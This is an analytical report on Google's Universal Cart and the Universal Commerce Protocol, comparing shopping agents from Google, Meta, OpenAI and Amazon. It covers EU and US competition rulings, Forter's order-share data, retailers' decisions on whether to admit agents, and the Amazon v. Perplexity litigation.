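In June, Google's *Open rails for agentic commerce at Open Source Summit North America 2026* (2026) argued that "a standard for everyone should be shaped by everyone". Google wrote that merchants and developers can test UCP, suggest new functions and help make sure it serves more than the largest companies.

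The economic argument is stronger than the one about participation, because a shared standard means Google's smaller rivals can also afford to connect to thousands of shops. A shop that builds UCP checkout for Google can reuse most of that work to sell through another agent, so joining Google doesn't have to tie the shop to Google.

Shopify's stores provide some evidence that an open protocol makes an open market. A new agent can search their products through one service, and the same product data already reaches ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The case is weaker for large retailers, which may use UCP with Google while remaining closed to agents they don't know.

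### Search, ranking and the wallet

Critics reply that Google doesn't need to control the standard if it controls how people find shops and pay. UCP Checker reports that the German publication Shoptechblog thinks the real competition is over ranking, paid placement and the relationship with the customer. On this view, a competitor can copy UCP for free but still lacks Google's audience, its power to decide which shops people see, and its users' saved payment details.

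Google's audience is the most convincing part of this objection, because few shops can ignore Google as they could a small agent. *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption* (Gillham, 2026) cites a study in which AI chatbots brought less than 0.2 per cent of visits to online shops. Google's unpaid search results brought about 200 times as many, which implies a share of up to about 40 per cent.

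Google's large search audience has not yet given it a large share of agents' purchases. Meta's Muse was far ahead of Google in Forter's holiday data, although this could change quickly because Google's agent had only just become able to pay. For now, Muse's lead shows that a company can attract shoppers to an agent without owning the leading search engine.

Ranking matters because UCP does not tell an agent which shop to prefer. If three shops with perfect UCP profiles sell the same lamp for $60 with free delivery, the agent's choice still decides who gets the sale. Gillham suggests that agents could one day charge shops for priority. Every agent has this power, so it harms competition mainly when shoppers have no good alternative to the agent they use.

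The wallet seems a weaker source of control than the saved cart. Google's native checkout accepts only Google Pay, and nearly all the stores UCP Checker examined declared just two payment handlers, one for Google Pay and one for cards through Shopify. But a shopper can add a card to another wallet in a few minutes, while moving a cart with 40 saved items and their price alerts would take more work. UCP covers messages between agents and shops, so it gives shoppers no way to move a saved cart from Google to a competitor.

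Both sides can be right, because they may be describing different barriers. UCP makes it cheaper for a new agent to connect to shops, especially on Shopify, but does little to help it attract shoppers. If new agents fail mostly because they can't connect to enough shops, UCP should help competition a great deal. If they fail because people keep starting their shopping on Google, competition law is likely to matter more than the protocol.

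### The European decision on self-preferencing

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets extra rules for the largest online platforms. One rule forbids a platform from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, which is called self-preferencing.

On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million for two breaches of the DMA (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Of this, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in Search, including shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. The other €430 million was for restricting how app developers on Google Play direct customers to offers elsewhere. The full decision on Search (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026) lists Google's comparison-shopping service among those the company favoured.

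The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, calculates that the Search fine equals 0.13 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which implies an annual turnover of about €354 billion. Further penalties can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or roughly €48 million a day. Ten days of the maximum penalty would cost more than the Search fine.

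Google began changing its European search results in September. Rival specialist services such as Booking.com and Expedia can now appear before Google's own, according to *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026). Google warned that the changes would make results worse, but *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind the warning came from Google. The Commission does not appear to have announced whether the changes are sufficient. One online summary, *Google fined €890M in the first Digital Markets Act ruling on self-preferencing*, reports that Google said it would appeal, which would not suspend its duty to comply.

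A separate EU order could weaken Google's advantage in search more directly. It requires Google to give rival search engines and AI chatbots five years of access to daily search records at cost-based prices. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tried and failed to remove more than 90 per cent of unique queries from the data. Unusual queries can be valuable for shopping because a competitor with little data may not know which products satisfy the few people who search for "clip-on lamp for a top bunk".

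### What the decision means for the cart

The July decision did not cover Universal Cart, which had not launched. Rijo notes that the decision also made no finding on AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search. The Commission and Google are still discussing how the principles should apply to those summaries and to AI Mode.

Constantin's launch story goes too far in describing the cart as "exactly that kind of placement" for which the Commission fined Google. The Commission objected to Google favouring its own services over competing ones, whereas the cart holds goods sold by other retailers. But the cart also compares offers and tracks prices. If Google launched it in Europe and put its button above links to independent price comparison sites, those sites could argue that Google was again favouring its own service. Google might reply that the cart is part of Search.

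Native checkout could raise another problem, because the DMA forbids a large platform from requiring businesses or shoppers to use its own payment service when they deal with each other through the platform. Google could argue that native checkout is optional, since shops can choose cart transfer instead. No regulator or court appears to have considered either question for the cart.

Google's published roadmap lists Canada, Australia and later the United Kingdom, but no EU country. Constantin writes that this "is not an oversight" and connects it to the fine. The connection is the journalist's inference, and Google does not appear to have confirmed it. Google published the roadmap in May, two months before the fine, so the fine cannot explain the EU's absence. The Commission's investigation could, because it began in March 2024. Europe's rules on confirming a payer's identity could also explain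 it, as could a preference for starting with English-speaking countries.

### The US search remedies

In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. In September 2025, the court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but barred it from exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. It also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026.

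For shopping, the ban on exclusive contracts may matter most. Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it cannot require the maker to exclude a competing assistant that also shops. Buyers could then choose between agents from the first day, though many may use the most prominent one.

The remedies do not regulate how Google ranks products or where it places its cart. In 2023, before the trial, the same court rejected several states' claim that Google's search results unfairly harmed specialist services, because the states had not shown harm to competition. The court found that Google had a monopoly in search text ads but not in search advertising as a whole, which includes the product ads that shops buy. In the US, the only country where Universal Cart has launched, a price comparison site that loses visitors to the cart therefore cannot rely on these remedies to demand equal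 placement.

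## Google's position among companies with shopping agents

Google is one of several companies whose software shops for people. In November 2026, other companies' agents placed far more orders than Google's. The companies disagree about how an agent should reach a shop, and therefore about how much permission it needs.

### Three ways to sell through an assistant

Google and OpenAI have both built a protocol checkout into an assistant, which sends orders through UCP or ACP.

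Amazon runs a closed store with its own assistant. Shoppers ask the assistant for advice and pay Amazon in the usual way, so Amazon needs no agreement from other retailers.

Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok are general agents that operate a shop's ordinary web pages.

| Strategy | What it needs from shops | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol checkout in an assistant | An interface, up-to-date product data and usually an agreement | It can't buy from shops that haven't joined |
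| Closed store with its own assistant | Nothing, for goods the store already sells | The assistant has little reason to point out a better offer elsewhere |
| General agent on store pages | Only that they don't block it | Shops can shut it out, and confusing pages can trip it up |

Suppose someone wants a $45 backpack from a small shop that supports neither UCP nor ACP. Google's native checkout can't process the purchase, and Amazon's assistant will probably suggest a different backpack. Muse can open the shop's website and try to buy the requested one, but this fails if the shop blocks automated browsers.

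Most of the large companies combine these approaches. OpenAI also has an agent that operates store pages, Google's Tasks mode appears to do the same, and Amazon buys some goods from other companies' websites.

### The field in May 2026

When Google announced Universal Cart, its strongest assets were search traffic, product listings, cards saved in Google Wallet, and YouTube, all of which predated its shopping agent. Merchants already maintained their product data in Google's Merchant Center, and shoppers already used the services where the cart would appear. *Google launches Universal Cart that follows you across Search, Gemini, YouTube* (Drecksler, 2026) called the cart "a significantly better implementation" of what OpenAI had attempted.

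Drecksler also thought Google's plan was better because the retailer would own the transaction. This is a weaker point, because the retailer was also the seller under OpenAI's protocol.

| Company | What US shoppers could do in May 2026 | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Buy single items in Search, or have a tracked item bought at a target price | Search traffic and saved cards | The cart had not launched |
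| OpenAI | Compare products in ChatGPT and usually pay in the shop's own checkout | Many people already asked ChatGPT what to buy | It had just cut back its own checkout |
| Microsoft | Pay inside Copilot at shops that took part | Partnerships with PayPal, Shopify and Stripe | No published order figures |
| Amazon | Ask its assistant, Rufus, and buy from Amazon or some outside brands | Its own store, saved cards and delivery network | Its assistant serves mainly one store |

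Microsoft introduced Copilot Checkout in January. Everything-PR's *Best Agentic Commerce Cases* (2026) still listed Microsoft among its ten cases in November, but there is little public evidence of how much people buy this way.

In April 2025, Amazon began testing Buy for Me, which makes purchases from other sites for its customers. A customer finds another brand's product in Amazon's app, and Amazon's software enters the customer's details on the brand's website. The brand ships the order and handles returns. In January 2026, some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon replied that the shops could opt out.

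### What OpenAI ended and what it kept

OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025. According to TechInformed, it first let people in the United States buy from US Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, and Shopify merchants and multi-item carts were to follow.

OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout as a general offer in March 2026. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026), it wrote that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts. Retail Insight Network reported that a spokesperson had earlier told reporters Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps", which are programs that retailers build to run inside ChatGPT.

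Shopify's description of checkout in ChatGPT was confusing. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) quoted a Shopify email promising merchants that buyers would "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". But in OpenAI's announcement, a Shopify executive explained that buyers would pay in the merchant's own online store, which opens in a browser within the ChatGPT app.

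OpenAI kept ACP and expanded its use, and merchants now use it to send ChatGPT their catalogues and promotions. By late March, Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had joined for this purpose. TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the March announcement.

That may explain why Forter was still recording ChatGPT orders through ACP in November, though other explanations are possible. For instance, Forter might count orders that people complete themselves in a merchant's checkout inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published a list of approved partners or said how many orders they receive.

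### Walmart's comparison

From November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, according to Albu (2026) in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Shoppers using it were roughly a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to Walmart's website.

A senior Walmart official called the experience unsatisfying, and Walmart left the programme. Walmart does not appear to have published the numbers of shoppers and orders behind the ratio, so outsiders can't check it. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment. People who click through to a shop may already be more determined to buy, and the products Walmart sold in ChatGPT may have differed from those that led people to its site.

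Still, the result is a warning for Google, because shoppers using its native checkout also pay away from the retailer's site. Google has some advantages that OpenAI lacked, including carts for several items and a card already on file. But Walmart, one of the best-known retailers in Google's cart, seems to prefer to keep control of much of the sale. In ChatGPT, it now has an app with account linking, loyalty benefits and its own payment system. When a shopper picks a Walmart item in Gemini, Walmart's assistant Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

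### Muse and ChatGPT Wallet

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for iOS, Android and the web. It had no advertising, and heavy users could pay for a subscription, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta was also looking for ways to earn money from commerce, so the questions about whose interests Google's agent serves could soon apply to Muse too.

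Muse pays through Stripe's Link, which issues a new card number for each purchase. Shops can accept this number like any other card number, so they don't have to adopt a new payment protocol. SiliconANGLE reported that Link also guarantees returns without a fee. This guarantee is more useful to a shopper whose agent buys the wrong shoes than Google's advice to contact the merchant.

CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reported that Muse was the top app in Apple's App Store two weeks after its launch, ahead of ChatGPT. The retail analyst Neil Saunders called this an important part of the journey but not "a tipping point". An app's rank is a poor measure of purchases, since people can download Muse and use it only for email.

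The cybersecurity company Cheq saw traffic from agents rise 100-fold in 45 days after Muse and another consumer agent, Instinct, came out, according to *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026). Agents were still a small fraction of all traffic, and Cheq sells tools for verifying agents.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the shopper reviews the items, total and card, then approves each purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token for the payment. OpenAI plans to let people set limits and hand over purchases completely later. In June, Visa was already promoting agents that pay without human approval (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*).

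Only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's paid plans, can use Wallet. Google's Tasks, which began supporting payments four days later, is free, so it was more widely available than Wallet by Black Friday.

### Who placed the orders in November

Forter has published each agent's share of agentic orders across its merchant network. Some figures cover the week of 23 to 29 November, and the others cover the 90 days from 1 September.

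| Agent | Share of orders, week | Share of orders, 90 days | Average order, 90 days | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | $229 | Store pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | 15% | $283 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | $238 | ACP |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | $235 | Store pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | $116 | UCP |

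Muse placed about 26 orders for each one that Forter attributed to Google. Protocols carried 20 per cent of that week's agentic orders, down from 85 per cent in the week of 7 September, when Muse had just launched. Most of the protocol orders in early September must have come from ChatGPT, since Forter lists only one other protocol agent, Google, and its share is tiny. ChatGPT was apparently still the leading shopping agent on this network then, months after OpenAI cut back Instant Checkout.

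Orders through protocols also grew afterwards, but general agents, which order through store pages, accounted for most of the increase. By the end of November, the total number of agentic orders was 16 times its level in the first week of September. If the week of 7 September was about as busy as the week before it, then for every 100 agentic orders that week there were about 1,600 at the end of November. Orders through protocols would have risen from 85 to 320, almost fourfold, while those through store pages would have risen from 15 to 1,280.

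### What these shares can show about Google

The figures are good evidence that Google's agents were placing few orders at Forter's merchants, but they don't reliably measure how much people bought with Google's help.

A shopper who saves a $60 lamp in Universal Cart, sends it to the shop's website and pays there has made an ordinary purchase. Forter would have no reason to credit the purchase to Google's agent, even if the shopper would never have found the lamp without Google.

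Even Google's 2 per cent could be too high, because Forter may count UCP orders that a person chose and paid for through native checkout. Google's average order of $116 gives this some support, since it is much closer to the $98 that Forter reports for direct purchases than to any other agent's average. But Google's shoppers may just buy cheaper kinds of product.

Forter could also be missing some of Google's orders. It lists Google only as a protocol agent, but Tasks appears to work through shops' pages, so Forter might not recognise its purchases. There can't have been many, because Tasks gained the ability to make payments less than a week before the weekly count began.

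Forter's data also covers only shops that use its fraud screening. If few of them offer Google's native checkout, Google's share will be low in the data even if the cart is popular elsewhere. The six listed agents account for all the orders, so either Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Buy for Me were very rare at these shops or Forter did not detect them. Forter works with OpenAI, though nothing suggests that this affected the figures.

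The market for shopping agents is very small. Agents placed only about one in 6,000 online orders over the Black Friday weekend. If people used Universal Cart for one online order in 1,000, Google was involved in about six times as many orders as all the agents combined. Google has published nothing that shows whether it reached that level.

### Which shops let agents in

A general agent depends on shops tolerating it, and Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks. The block began on the evening of Sunday 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the store's conditions of use.

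Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. It also argued that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages and so show people products without taking their shopping history into account. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

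Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block. At launch it had said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because the agent can use these details from secure storage without reading them. This addresses part of the security complaint, but not the complaint that Muse hides what it is, which matters to shops trying to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's software.

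Amazon also has a commercial motive. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, explained that retailers like Amazon want to keep shoppers' attention so they can sell it to advertisers and suggest extra purchases. If Muse buys a $12 phone cable without showing anyone the page, Amazon earns money from the cable but can't show the shopper an advert.

Amazon's principle is hard to reconcile with Buy for Me, which included some shops that had never agreed to take part. Amazon can reply that it lets shops leave, whereas Meta refused. But a small shop can't ask to leave until it notices that it has been listed.

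Shopify welcomed Muse. It has less to lose than Amazon, because it sells software and payment services to shops and usually benefits from a sale wherever the shopper started. Other companies have drawn the line in different places:

| Company | What it allows |
|---|---|
| QVC | Agents can complete purchases |
| Tapestry, the owner of Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools, but keeps agents off its own checkout |
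| Walmart | Lets shoppers choose products in Gemini, then Sparky takes over |
| United Airlines | Said on 11 November that it would block agents from booking tickets |
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents while it builds its own |

Tapestry's position suits Google best. A brand that worries about unknown software on its website can still sell through a company it has an agreement with. If many brands make the same choice, general agents will lose access to shops that Google can still sell from.

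OpenAI warned that websites may block agents by accident and that fraud checks can reject genuine orders. It has published instructions for letting ChatGPT's agents through. General agents are affected most because they can look like the bots that security systems are built to block.

Google can't count on being exempt everywhere from blocks on shopping agents. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. That would hurt any company that hopes to offer a complete shopping service, since PYMNTS found that 59.7 per cent of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website.

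### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of whether a shop can keep agents out is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon argued that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and without identifying itself. The main federal law at issue was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

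A district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts on 9 March 2026. The court found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given theirs. On appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called the Assistant's conduct "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

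The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, set out:

1. The browser on the shopper's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
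4. The browser on the shopper's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper, using the Assistant as a tool, was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law or a similar Californian one. They were also not persuaded by Amazon's claim that it would suffer harm if the Assistant failed to pick the best price or product. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

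Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, in what appears to be the latest ruling in the case (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision is narrow. The judges assessed Amazon's chances at an early stage of the lawsuit, which continues. They did not order Amazon to admit agents, so Amazon can still try to block them by technical means. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stressed that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers contact the shop directly.

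That exception could matter for Muse. Axios described it as using a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and because people can reach it from any phone or browser, it probably runs on Meta's servers. If so, Meta's computers contact the shop directly, and Meta would have a harder time making the argument that helped Perplexity. The same would be true of Google's Tasks if it works that way.

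Amazon changed its approach on 21 September, when it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, and Amazon can prove it, the August reasoning would lose its factual basis. The contract argument has a difficulty too, because Amazon's customers, rather than Perplexity, accepted the conditions of use. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity was also bound by them, or that it wrongly caused customers to break them.

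### Whether Google leads or trails

The reasons to think Google leads are its reach, through Search and the Gemini app, and its agreements with large retailers. None of the agreements appears to be exclusive, which limits the advantage they give Google. Target, Sephora and Wayfair also supply their catalogues to ChatGPT, Walmart has an app there, and Shopify works with nearly every company that has a shopping agent. Google's main advantage is that some of these retailers let it take payment, whereas most of OpenAI's named partners joined only to have their products found.

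Google's wide reach has so far done little to help its shopping agents. Meta's Muse accounted for about half of the agentic orders on Forter's network within three months, partly because Meta did not ask retailers for permission first. This approach helped Muse grow quickly, but Amazon's block showed how easily a large store can stop it.

The cart launched three weeks after the end of summer, still in time for the holidays, so its lateness is a minor part of the case against Google. The agent's delay probably hurt Google more, since Muse could pay for things ten weeks before Tasks could. People who wanted to try an agent in September or October had little reason to wait for Google's.

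Based on evidence up to early December, Google clearly trails in purchases made by agents. It may well lead in purchases that people make themselves inside an AI service, but only Google has the figures. Its prospects with agents depend heavily on whether shops let them buy through ordinary web pages. If most shops continue to allow this, Google's agreements with retailers will give it little advantage, because Muse can buy from the same shops without any. If more shops follow Amazon or Tapestry, agents will need permission to buy, which many retailers have already given Google.
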